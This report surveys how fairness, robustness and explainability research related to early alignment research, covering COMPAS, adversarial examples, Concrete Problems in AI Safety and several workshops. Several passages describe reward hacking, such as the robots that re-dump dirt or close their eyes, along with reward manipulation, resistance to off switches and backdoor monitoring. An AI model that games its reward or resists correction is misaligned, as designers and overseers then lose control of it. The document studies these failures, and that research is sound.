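# How trustworthy machine learning research shaped alignment research, and where the two parted

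## What were trustworthy machine learning and alignment research?

Trustworthy machine learning is research on making learned models fair, robust, explainable and private. (A learned model is a program that a computer fits to examples, rather than one whose rules a programmer writes.) Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, especially as the systems become more capable. Both fields deal with systems that score well on the usual tests but still do something their makers did not want. Around 2015, though, researchers in the two fields had different backgrounds, worried about different kinds of systems and had little to do with one another.

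The term "trustworthy machine learning" was barely in use at that point, and separate groups of researchers were working on different failures.

### A biased risk score

Fairness, in machine learning, is the study of whether a model's errors and benefits fall unequally on different groups or people. The standard case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared defendants' scores with whether they reoffended within two years of being scored, and published the results in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 black defendants (about 45%) as medium or high risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). Among those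 who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than black defendants to have received a low score (48% compared with 28%).

By another measure, the score treated the two groups about equally. Among those with a medium or high score, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Critics argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS itself to be biased.

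Much of the dispute is over which measure of fairness matters. In ProPublica's data, about 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When the rates differ, a score that raises any false alarms can't give both groups the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate, and the same share of correct predictions among those it predicts will reoffend. Wing (2020) notes more generally in *Trustworthy AI* that there are many reasonable notions of fairness and that some are incompatible. More data won't settle which definition to use, so somebody has to choose one.

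The field predates ProPublica's COMPAS story. A 2014 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, was called *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. Its organizers were responding to a White House report from that year on "big data", which warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody meant them to. The COMPAS story gave researchers a concrete case to argue over, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits it with helping to drive the research.

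### A misread image

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. Such an input is an adversarial example, a term that comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started from photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled correctly, and looked for the smallest change to each that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. Write $x$ for the image, as a list of $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, $f$ for the classifier, $l$ for the wrong label and $r$ for the change. The problem is then:

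$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^n$$

Finding the smallest change to an image that makes a network give it a chosen wrong label is hard to do exactly, so "Intriguing properties of neural networks" used an approximation, which was good enough. The altered photographs look the same as the originals to a person, but AlexNet labeled every altered photograph in the paper's illustration an ostrich.

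Random noise misleads classifiers far less than adversarial changes do. The team added noise so heavy to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. It got none right with adversarial changes, which were far fainter. Many of the adversarial images also misled other networks, including some with a different design or different training data, so the effect can't be a fluke of one training run.

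In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a cause of adversarial examples. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel shifts by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is the average size of the weights. A photograph has so many pixels that the total can change a lot even though no single pixel changes visibly. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

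Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to dating the subject from these papers. Ten years earlier, security researchers had shown that a spammer could get past a learned filter by changing a few words in a message while leaving it readable. So this strand had two beginnings, a practical fight with people who have a motive to cheat and a puzzle about what networks learn. Szegedy and colleagues worked on the puzzle. They spend the first half of their paper on whether single units inside a network carry meaning, which is a question about explanation, not attackers. Researchers still study adversarial perturbations, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

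### An unexplained loan refusal

Explainability covers methods that give people reasons for a model's output. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan. The loan officer may be unable to tell the applicant why, because the model combines a huge number of coefficients in ways nobody can follow. One remedy is a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the application that would have led to approval. In the example in *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018), the applicant learns that the model refused the loan because of an annual income of 30,000 dollars and a balance of 200 dollars. The method works by varying the inputs and recording the outputs, without examining the inside of the model.

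Mathematically, this is nearly the same search as the one that produced the images misclassified as ostriches, since both look for the smallest change to an input that flips the answer. The result counts as an attack in one case and as a service to the customer in the other, an early hint that the strands had more in common than their members' concerns did.

Law did much to start explainability research. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, argued that the EU's new data protection law would effectively let people demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. That reading is doubtful because, as *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) points out, the binding article gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the decision, while the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a part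 of the law's preamble. Researchers still took the supposed right as a reason to build tools. American lenders had a firmer duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that this duty applied even when they used complicated algorithms.

Researchers also wanted explanations so they could catch models that were right for the wrong reasons. Varshney, writing in *XRDS* (2019), a magazine for computing students, mentions models that diagnosed disease from chest x-rays but gave weight to text printed on the image instead of the patient's anatomy. He had doubts about explaining such models after the fact, because the opaque model still makes the prediction and the explanation sometimes disagrees with it, most often where the model lacks robustness.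 He preferred models simple enough for people to read.

### How the umbrella name arrived

The term "trustworthy" came from computer security. Wing traces it to the 1999 National Academies report *Trust in Cyberspace*, US National Science Foundation (NSF) funding programs that began in 2001, and a memo on "trustworthy computing" that Bill Gates sent to Microsoft staff in January 2002. In that tradition, the word covered reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI, Wing adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability and ethics, and treats the list as open-ended.

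Some who adopted the word used it more narrowly. In October 2018 the NSF announced an award for a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, as Price (2018) reported in *National Science Foundation (NSF) Awards $78.2 Million (225+ New Projects)*. Penn State, which leads the center, describes its work as security research on how attackers can exploit learned models and how to stop them. A few months later Varshney used the same phrase to cover robustness, fairness, interpretability, documentation and even the use of machine learning for good causes. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) calls it an umbrella term, and reports that researchers in the various subfields invented their methods independently and then converged on much the same mathematics. By contrast, *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes the available approaches as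 fragmented.

Derzsy, Majumdar and Malik (2021), in *An Interpretable Graph-based Mapping of Trustworthy Machine Learning Research*, tried to measure how the field's topics are connected. They gathered the titles, keywords and abstracts of 7,107 machine learning papers, plus 221 from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. About 7% of the total counted as trustworthy machine learning. Using nine-tenths of the papers, they linked two words whenever both appeared in the same abstract and gave more weight to pairs that did so often. They then used an algorithm to group the words into densely linked clusters, and checked which clusters contained 41 word stems typical of the field.

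Twenty-six of the 41 fell into one cluster, which combined fairness terms ("fair", "bias" and "discrimin") with explainability terms ("interpret" and "transpar"). Another seven, mostly about privacy, formed a separate cluster, which the three researchers attributed to privacy being an older and more theoretical subject. The other eight were scattered.

The map doesn't include robustness because none of the 41 stems concerns it, even though the three name robustness as part of the field in their introduction. This is probably because they built the list by starting with words like "bias" and "fairness" and looking for variants in the FAccT papers. Using FAccT papers also somewhat inflates the closeness of fairness and transparency, since both words are in the conference's name. Sharing an abstract is also a weaker tie than sharing methods or authors. The study provides decent evidence that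 privacy was separate, but little evidence for anything else.

### Alignment research in 2015

Alignment research grew out of arguments about machines that nobody had built. The best-known statement of these arguments was *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its core argument begins with the possibility that machines may one day far outdo people at nearly all intellectual work. Intelligence does not bring good goals with it, since a very capable system could in principle pursue almost any goal. Whatever its goal, the system would usually be better able to achieve it with more resources and by staying switched on. A superintelligent system with a slightly wrong goal could therefore do enormous damage without any malice, and people might not get a second try.

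Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and co-founder of the group that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, had made similar arguments since the early 2000s under the name "friendly AI". He especially stressed how hard it is to write down what people value. If the description leaves out one value, a powerful optimizer may sacrifice it completely to get more of the others.

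Every step of this argument is open to doubt. Perhaps such machines were centuries off. Perhaps they would not pursue long-term goals, or engineers would notice a wrong goal early and fix it like any other bug. In 2015 no experiment could settle the matter, because there was no system to run it on.

That largely explains why alignment had so few ties to mainstream machine learning, where people built their reputations by training models and beating scores on shared benchmarks. MIRI's 2014 research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, was about idealized reasoners. Its problems included how a system could trust a successor smarter than itself, and how to build a system that would not resist correction. The tools were mathematical logic and decision theory, and much of the writing appeared in books, technical reports and blog posts instead of conference proceedings. Some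 prominent people in machine learning thought the worry was premature. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The main exception was Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who was publicly taking the arguments seriously by 2014.

### Distribution shift, specification and reward hacking

Under the difference in subject matter, the two sides were already using some of the same ideas.

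Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier that has to tell sea turtles from tortoises. Most photographs of sea turtles have blue water in the background, so the model can do well by learning the background color and ignoring the animal. It will probably fail on a photograph of a sea turtle on a beach. Yudkowsky told a very similar, probably apocryphal story in a 2008 essay, about an army network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Neither case involves an attacker, which distinguishes distribution shift from an adversarial example, where somebody picks the input because the model fails on it.

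A specification is the statement, in a reward, a loss function or data, of what a system is supposed to do. In ordinary supervised learning, where the model learns from labeled examples, most of it fits on one line:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the model $f$, each of the $n$ training examples pairs an input $x$ with a correct label $y$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Training makes the average penalty as small as possible. The formula has no term for groups of people, faint changes to pixels or reasons for a decision, so a model can do very well on it and still produce a biased score, a misread image or an unexplained refusal.

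The training data are part of the specification too. Varshney argues that if the world already puts some people at a systematic disadvantage, data that accurately reflect it are the wrong data, and that training data should capture "what could be" instead of what is. This makes unfairness a problem of telling the machine the right thing, which is roughly how Yudkowsky and Bostrom described their own problem.

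Reward hacking is scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. In their textbook, Russell and Peter Norvig describe a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up. Its best strategy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt back out and clean it again. More training makes this worse, since a better optimizer finds the trick sooner. More varied photographs would improve the turtle classifier, but the robot needs a different reward. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a narrow set of photographs is also a poor statement of what the designer wanted.

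### Words that mean several things

These literatures often use the same words in different senses, which misleads people who move between them. When Patrick McDaniel, who directs the NSF center, promised "a new science of safe machine learning" in the announcement from Penn State, he meant systems that attackers cannot exploit. For Bostrom's readers, safety meant avoiding catastrophe. Varshney used "aligned" without reference to superintelligence, describing unfairness as behavior "not aligned with the values of society". Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020) warn that the words in policy documents, such as ethics, justice and accountability, do not correspond one-to-one to technical properties, and the official definitions of trustworthy AI that governments later wrote did not fix this. According to CSET's *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, a significant minority of papers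 with the keyword "reliability" are about using AI to make some other system more reliable.

This report uses the following terms consistently, even where a source uses them differently. "Trustworthy machine learning" covers research on fairness, robustness, explainability and privacy, including work done before the name became common. "Alignment research" is technical work on getting AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend, whatever its authors called it. The "AI safety community" is a social group centered on accidents, alignment and catastrophic risk, and the "AI ethics community" is one centered on fairness, accountability and present harms. A person can do alignment research without belonging to the AI safety community, and plenty of work on adversarial robustness comes from people in neither community.

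## How did alignment researchers first present their problems to machine learning researchers?

In June 2016, six machine learning researchers turned the worry about badly specified goals into a list of problems that people could run experiments on. Three worked at Google Brain, then Google's deep learning group, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and UC Berkeley. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), described five ways a learning system could cause harm its designers didn't intend. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) calls the paper the "classic statement" of the modern AI safety problem.

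Dario Amodei explained his reasons that summer in an interview, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. Machine learning researchers had already studied parts of the subject, but in scattered papers, often about a single application. He found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but he wanted to work on systems that people were already building or would soon build, because he could test his ideas on them.

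### Five problems and one robot

Most of the five problems concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Amodei and colleagues sort the problems by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it impractical to evaluate often. Or the objective may be fine, but the system may not have learned enough yet. They illustrate each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

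A robot rewarded for moving a box across a room can cause **negative side effects**, such as knocking over a vase, that the reward doesn't account for. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room contains many other things the robot can break. A general penalty for changing the room is hard to define. If the penalty measures how far the room is from its starting state, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing anything. If it compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, the designer has to define "nothing", and suddenly stopping may be harmful when the robot is holding a heavy box.

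In **reward hacking**, a system earns its reward without doing what its designer intended. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes. If a designer notices that a robot usually uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards bleach use, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues argue that such cases have general causes, such as rewards that depend on imperfect sensors, rather than just careless designers, and that research can address those causes.

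**Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray phones. Nobody would want it to ask about every object, so it has to learn from a little good feedback and a lot of unreliable feedback that is easier to get. One proposed experiment tests whether a system can still learn a simple task, such as balancing a pole, nearly as well when it sees its reward in only a random 10% of attempts.

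The problem of safe exploration arises because a system that learns by trial and error has to try unfamiliar actions, some of which can't be undone. A cleaning robot, for example, might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers training a robot helicopter can write a rule that makes it climb whenever it gets too near the ground, but such rules only work for dangers the engineers can list beforehand.

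One problem was distribution shift, where a system is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. For example, cleaning methods that a robot learned in a factory may be too harsh for an office. The main concern is that the robot won't detect the difference.

Machine learning researchers had already written a lot about safe exploration and distribution shift, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly reviews that work. There was less research on side effects and reward hacking, and some of it came from MIRI and from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The paper therefore listed problems that its readers already respected alongside ones that many of them had dismissed as speculation.

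### Why "accidents"?

Amodei and colleagues call all five problems "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behavior caused by poor design. People worried about superintelligence had used the word for much larger disasters. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said in 2012 that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) counts a robot breaking a vase as an accident. It argued that there was no need to invoke superintelligence to discuss accidents, and that doing so could lead to speculation that "lacked precision", as critics had complained. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called the problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems. But Amodei thought that Bostrom's scenarios were largely the same problems in a far more powerful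 system. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI Safety Problems* (2016), Paul Christiano and Greg Brockman described preventing accidents as "ensuring that AI systems do what people actually want them to do", which is nearly a definition of alignment.

This let people with very different views work on the same problems. A researcher could study reward hacking in a video game without believing anything about superintelligence, and a colleague who thought superintelligence was dangerous could see the work as practice. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed the problems as relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. Amodei said that even Oren Etzioni, a prominent skeptic of long-term worries, praised the paper, which Amodei attributed to its giving people something they could work on. Amodei co-wrote the paper, so he is not a neutral judge of its reception. The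 paper was also not independent of the people worried about advanced AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a blog post for the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that four of the six authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy.

The word "accident" had a drawback, because it implies a designer who meant well and nobody attacking the system, and it tends to suggest that nobody is to blame. David Krueger, in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), objected that much of the risk of a permanent catastrophe comes from negligence or from the situation companies are in, and so fits neither of the usual two categories, accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, had already added "structure" as a third. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied to Krueger that "accident" can carry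 plenty of blame when a company releases a product. For example, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah seems right about how people use the word, but the 2016 definition still leads researchers to look for the cause in the system's design, which matters for the car crashes discussed below.

### What the distribution-shift problem took from statistics

The section on distribution shift borrows the most from older work. The training data come from a distribution $p_0$, and the data the system meets in use come from a distribution $p^*$. Engineers usually have many labeled examples from $p_0$ and few or none from $p^*$. Amodei and colleagues want a model that often does well on $p^*$ and can detect when it is doing badly.

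Statisticians had a method for part of this. It relies on the covariate shift assumption, which for an input $x$ and correct answer $y$ is:

$$p_0(y\mid x)=p^*(y\mid x)$$

The mix of inputs can change, but any particular input has the same chance of each answer as before. If that holds, engineers can estimate how well the model will do in use by weighting each labeled example from the old setting by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that the kinds of examples that will be more common in use count for more.

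Suppose that 90% of the labeled recordings for a speech recognizer are clean and 10% are noisy, but half the recordings it meets in use will be noisy. It gets 5% of clean recordings and 30% of noisy ones wrong. On the original mix, its error rate is $0.9\times5\%+0.1\times30\%=7.5\%$. The weight for a clean recording is $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$ and the weight for a noisy one is $0.5/0.1=5$, so the estimated error rate in use is:

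$$0.9\times0.56\times5\%+0.1\times5\times30\%\approx17.5\%$$

That is more than twice the original figure, and nobody had to transcribe recordings from the new setting to get it. Engineers can also retrain the recognizer with the same weights.

The method becomes unreliable when the two settings differ greatly. If only one of 1,000 labeled recordings were noisy, it would have a weight of 500. The estimated error rate would be about 2.5% if the recognizer got that recording right and about 52.5% if it didn't.

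The assumption can also be false. In some American accents "pin" and "pen" sound the same, so a sound that nearly always meant "pin" in the training data may often mean "pen" in use. Reweighting doesn't help when the same $x$ has different answers in training and in use. The engineers can't check for this because they have no labeled examples from the new setting. Amodei and colleagues therefore call the assumption "untestable" and warn that relying on it could lead to silent failures.

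"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" draws on econometrics for methods that assume less about the data. It also discusses ways of estimating a model's error rate from unlabeled data alone. Even when a model cannot give good answers, such an estimate could at least reveal that its answers are bad, and a robot could then stop or ask for help.

### Fairness, privacy, security and transparency as neighbors

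Amodei and colleagues list the older strands near the end of the paper, under "Related Efforts". These are privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy, each with a one-line question and some references. The question for fairness is "How can we make sure ML systems don't discriminate?" They write that research on these topics is urgent and promising and probably overlaps with their own, but they propose no experiments on any of them.

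The same section describes Bostrom and MIRI as part of a "futurist community" whose work is more philosophical and has had little to do with modern machine learning. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" thus presents itself as about as far from alignment's founders as from fairness researchers, but its content is much closer to the founders' work. It acknowledges that MIRI had studied some of the same problems, including systems that tamper with their own reward, and it traces a version of the side-effects problem to an earlier discussion of "low impact" agents. None of its five problems has a similar origin in fairness research.

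Adversarial robustness had a larger role than the other neighboring fields. "Security" is listed among those fields, but adversarial examples also appear in the discussion of reward hacking. If a neural network learns to judge how well a task went, the system being trained may find situations that the network wrongly rates highly, much as an attacker finds an image that fools a classifier. One suggested defense is adversarial training, which means searching for inputs the network gets wrong and training it on them.

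In the interview, Amodei also discussed a fairness failure, but he treated it as distribution shift. Google Photos had labeled black people as gorillas. By his account, much of the training data showed white people, and the system should have detected that the input was unfamiliar and been more careful. The diagnosis is reasonable, but a fairness researcher would find the remedy incomplete, because a system that declines to label photographs of black people avoids the insult but still works worse for them. Amodei and colleagues sort failures by what went wrong in the design process, and that scheme has no natural place for the question of whom the errors affect.

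### Specification, robustness and assurance

DeepMind researchers soon reorganized the list in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a set of small games that test eight safety problems. In each game the system receives a reward, and a hidden score measures how well it does what the designers wanted. If the reward and the hidden score differ, the game poses a specification problem, such as side effects or reward hacking. If they are the same and the difficulty lies in scoring well safely, the game poses a robustness problem, such as handling adversaries or distribution shift.

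In September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini added a third category, assurance, in the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog, according to *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, an announcement on an alignment research forum. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, later adopted the three categories in a brief. It defined assurance as the ability of human operators to easily analyze and understand a system.

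The new scheme covered all the older strands. The organizers of a 2019 workshop used it to bring near-term and long-term safety researchers together. They put fairness under specification, next to reward hacking, and interpretability and privacy under assurance (Krakovna, 2019, *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*).

Each strand had to change a little to fit. Treating unfairness as a specification problem works well when biased data misrepresent what everybody wanted. It works less well for COMPAS, where people disagreed about which measure of fairness they wanted. The games assume that the designers have the correct hidden score, but a county deciding whom to release before trial has no such score.

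Explanations, meanwhile, got a different audience. The applicant in the loan example wanted reasons so that she could do something about a refusal, whereas assurance is for the people who run the system. By 2025 Google DeepMind was going further in that direction. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), interpretability helps to strengthen measures such as monitoring and access control, which are there to limit harm "even if the model is misaligned". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.)

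### Alignment as one area of four

Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, two of the 2016 paper's six authors, also helped write its successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). *Unsolved Problems* divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce dangers around a system, for instance by defending the computers it runs on against hackers.

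Alignment here means building models that represent human values and safely optimize them. It includes learning values that are hard to state, avoiding unintended consequences and preventing "proxy gaming", another name for reward hacking. Safe exploration and scalable oversight no longer have their own headings.

Hendrycks and colleagues include adversarial robustness as a problem in its own right, but they complain that researchers concentrate too much on tiny changes to images. A malware author, for example, only needs a program that gets past the detector, and it doesn't have to look almost identical to a harmless one. Of the twelve problems they rate by neglect, adversarial robustness is the only one in the least neglected category, which covers the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. They still think alignment needs it, because a learned measure of human values has to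 withstand a system that is searching for errors in that measure.

Explainability has no heading of its own, but monitoring covers much of its purpose. Part of monitoring is calibration, which means that when a model gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain 70% of the time, so that people know when to overrule the model. Another part is searching models for hidden functions, including "backdoors" planted by an attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues were wary of explanations written by the models themselves, because those from language models of the time were often fluent but entirely fabricated.

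Much as in 2016, privacy, fairness and ethics are outside the paper's scope, although its authors "strongly support" work on them. The paper does include fairness under alignment, as one of the values a model should learn, together with wellbeing and people getting what they deserve. Teaching a model this value is different from measuring how its errors fall on different groups. A model could be good at judging fairness in stories while making more mistakes about some people than others.

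*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a set of tests for advanced AI, keeps the original list's heading "negative side effects" but adds unauthorized access and privacy breaches by AI agents to it.

### Two crashes and a cancer tool

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) checked the 2016 paper's vocabulary against real failures. Both were at the AI Now Institute, a New York University center that studied the social effects of AI. They matched three of the paper's five problems with actual cases and looked at what investigators had blamed for each failure.

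An Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The operator, who was there to step in, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that "they rarely did so" and blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

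In May 2016, about six weeks before *Concrete Problems* came out, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida. The system didn't distinguish the truck's white side from the sky, so it didn't warn the driver or brake. The driver could have taken over at any time. The NTSB named his overreliance on the automation among the causes and found that Tesla's method of checking drivers' attention didn't work well enough.

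Raji and Dobbe classify both crashes as safe exploration problems because the companies were collecting training data on public roads, but the category fits only loosely. Exploration in the 2016 sense means trying an unfamiliar action to learn from it, and neither car was doing that when it failed to detect what was in front of it. Distribution shift fits better, particularly the concern about systems that fail without detecting the failure, but it isn't one of the three problems that Raji and Dobbe examine. The 2016 terms therefore describe the software failures better than Raji and Dobbe acknowledge.

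The 2016 list does much worse with the people. Amodei and colleagues rely on people in their own remedies, so it isn't enough to reply that the list was only meant for machine learning researchers and that other experts study inattentive drivers. They suggest checking risky actions with a human and having a system ask for human input when it is unsure. They recognize that human attention is limited and that there may be no time to ask, but they don't consider that a supervisor may stop paying attention because the system usually works, or that a company may own a monitoring tool and hardly use it. Both cars had a human safeguard of roughly the kind the paper recommends.

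The Watson case is weaker evidence. The M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an IBM tool that recommended cancer treatments. Privacy law kept IBM from using patient records, so the tool relied on official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to be useful. Raji and Dobbe treat this as a failure of scalable oversight, because the developers had to train on a substitute for what they cared about. They add that in 2018 a new drug led to a change in the lung cancer guidelines after a trial of 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and that four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

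The 2016 vocabulary describes the drug example well. The same patient now has a different best treatment, so $p_0(y\mid x)$ and $p^*(y\mid x)$ are no longer equal, and the covariate shift assumption fails. The drug can't explain why the hospital's project ended, although Raji and Dobbe suggest it does, because the article they cite for its end dates from 2017. Since they also report that no physician trusted the tool enough to use it on actual patients, it is hard to call the case an accident. It looks more like an expensive purchase of the wrong technology, a problem that none of the five categories covers.

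A few chosen cases can't show how common any kind of failure is. Raji and Dobbe also overstate the gap when they say that work on AI safety neglects mistakes in engineering practice, since the 2016 definition of accidents includes implementation errors. Their criticism about organizations is stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues partly share this concern, since they include an organization's ability to operate a system safely among their risks and warn that people may defer too much to models. But the remedies they propose are still mostly better models and better detectors, and CSET's brief explicitly excludes operator training from what it calls AI safety.

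Raji and Dobbe's Netflix example fits the 2016 definition less well. Netflix ran a public contest to improve its recommendations, and subscribers filed a class action accusing it of exposing their private records in the process. An accident is by definition unintended, so the word doesn't describe a harm that a company can foresee and accepts because it benefits. Defenders of the definition can answer that the law should deal with such harms, and Netflix did cancel a contest after the suit. Raji and Dobbe reply that American law protects video records unusually well, and that harms with less legal protection, such as screen addiction, have not yet changed companies' decisions much.

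## Where did the researchers meet, and who moved between the groups?

Fairness researchers already had their own meeting when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out. Machine learning researchers mostly meet at large annual conferences, whose peer-reviewed papers count toward jobs and promotions. They also meet at one-day workshops attached to those conferences. The workshops are easier to start and often publish no formal proceedings.

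### From a fairness workshop to a conference

The 2014 fairness workshop, FAT/ML, was part of that year's NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) in Montreal. The workshop's NeurIPS page lists several questions that its organizers, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, wanted machine learning researchers to work on. They included how a classifier can be accurate without discriminating, how people can test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy, and whether a classifier would stay accurate once the public knew which signal it relied on. This last question is close to the problem of spammers learning what a filter looks for, and to reward hacking.

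Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who sat on the closing panel, described the day in a post on her blog mathbabe, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). One team had created fake web users who differed only in gender, and found that Google showed the "men" far more ads for coaching toward jobs paying over $200,000. Another team proposed ranking people within their own group and then comparing only the ranks, which O'Neil called "essentially affirmative action" and defended. Foster Provost presented a method for listing which of a person's Facebook "likes" contributed most to a model's prediction that the person was gay. So researchers working on fairness and explainability met from the start, along with lawyers and people who advised civil rights groups, but O'Neil mentions no talk about advanced AI.

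Within four years the workshop had led to a full conference, called FAT\*. The organizers expected over 450 people at New York University's law school in February 2018, according to a press release from the conference, which has been called FAccT since 2020. The program had 17 peer-reviewed papers, two of which won awards. One was a mathematical study of how much accuracy a classifier loses when it has to be fair, and the other was a case study of a tool that helps staff screen calls about child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Barocas was the general chair, and Sorelle Friedler, who had presented the ranking idea in Montreal, co-chaired the program committee. In 2019 the conference affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists.

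Fairness researchers could now publish at a reviewed conference they ran themselves, so they needed workshops at the big machine learning conferences less. The new conference also drew them toward law and the social sciences, where few alignment researchers had any training.

### Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild

Alignment researchers and mainstream machine learning researchers first met to discuss reliability. In June 2016, the month *Concrete Problems* came out, its co-author Jacob Steinhardt helped run a workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild at ICML, another of the leading machine learning conferences. The call for papers (Steinhardt 2016, *CfP*) lists six organizers. Two of them, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, were at MIRI, whose agenda two years earlier had been about idealized reasoners. The others were Steinhardt and Percy Liang from Stanford, Tom Dietterich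 from Oregon State, and Adrian Weller from Cambridge.

The call covers how a system can cope with new or hostile inputs and adapt to large changes, and how people can monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. Its examples are self-driving cars and surgical assistants. A reader who knew MIRI's work might have noticed the question of how a system should act in a radically new situation when it is unsure of its own objective, or the hope for AI that is "robust and beneficial in the long run". The call mentions neither superintelligence nor fairness.

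The workshop returned that December at NIPS in Barcelona. Steinhardt, Liang and Weller organized it again, joined by David Duvenaud of Toronto and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was working on alignment at Berkeley. This time the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge University group that studies threats to human survival, co-sponsored it. CSER says it supports such workshops because they embed safety in the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish.

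CSER describes the workshop's 29 papers as papers "in AI safety". That is generous if safety means what it meant to CSER, since the workshop also invited work on ordinary problems such as corrupted data and miscalibrated models (NeurIPS, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*). Krakovna's *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (2016) identifies three of the papers as relevant to long-term safety, but she was choosing highlights, so there may have been more.

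One of the three is about a system that learns what its reward is while trying to maximize it, which can give it an incentive to manipulate the learning. Another is about the drawbacks of making robots obey an off switch. The third, which would have suited any machine learning workshop, is about a system that encounters fewer disasters as it gets better at avoiding them, gradually forgets what they look like and then repeats them. The proposed remedy is a separate model that estimates how likely each situation is to lead to a catastrophe within a certain number of steps.

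According to Krakovna, two other events at the same conference, one on machine learning and the law and one on interpretable models, dealt only with near-term issues. The researchers concerned with long-term issues were therefore meeting with people who worked on reliability, while much of the work on law and explanation was discussed at separate events.

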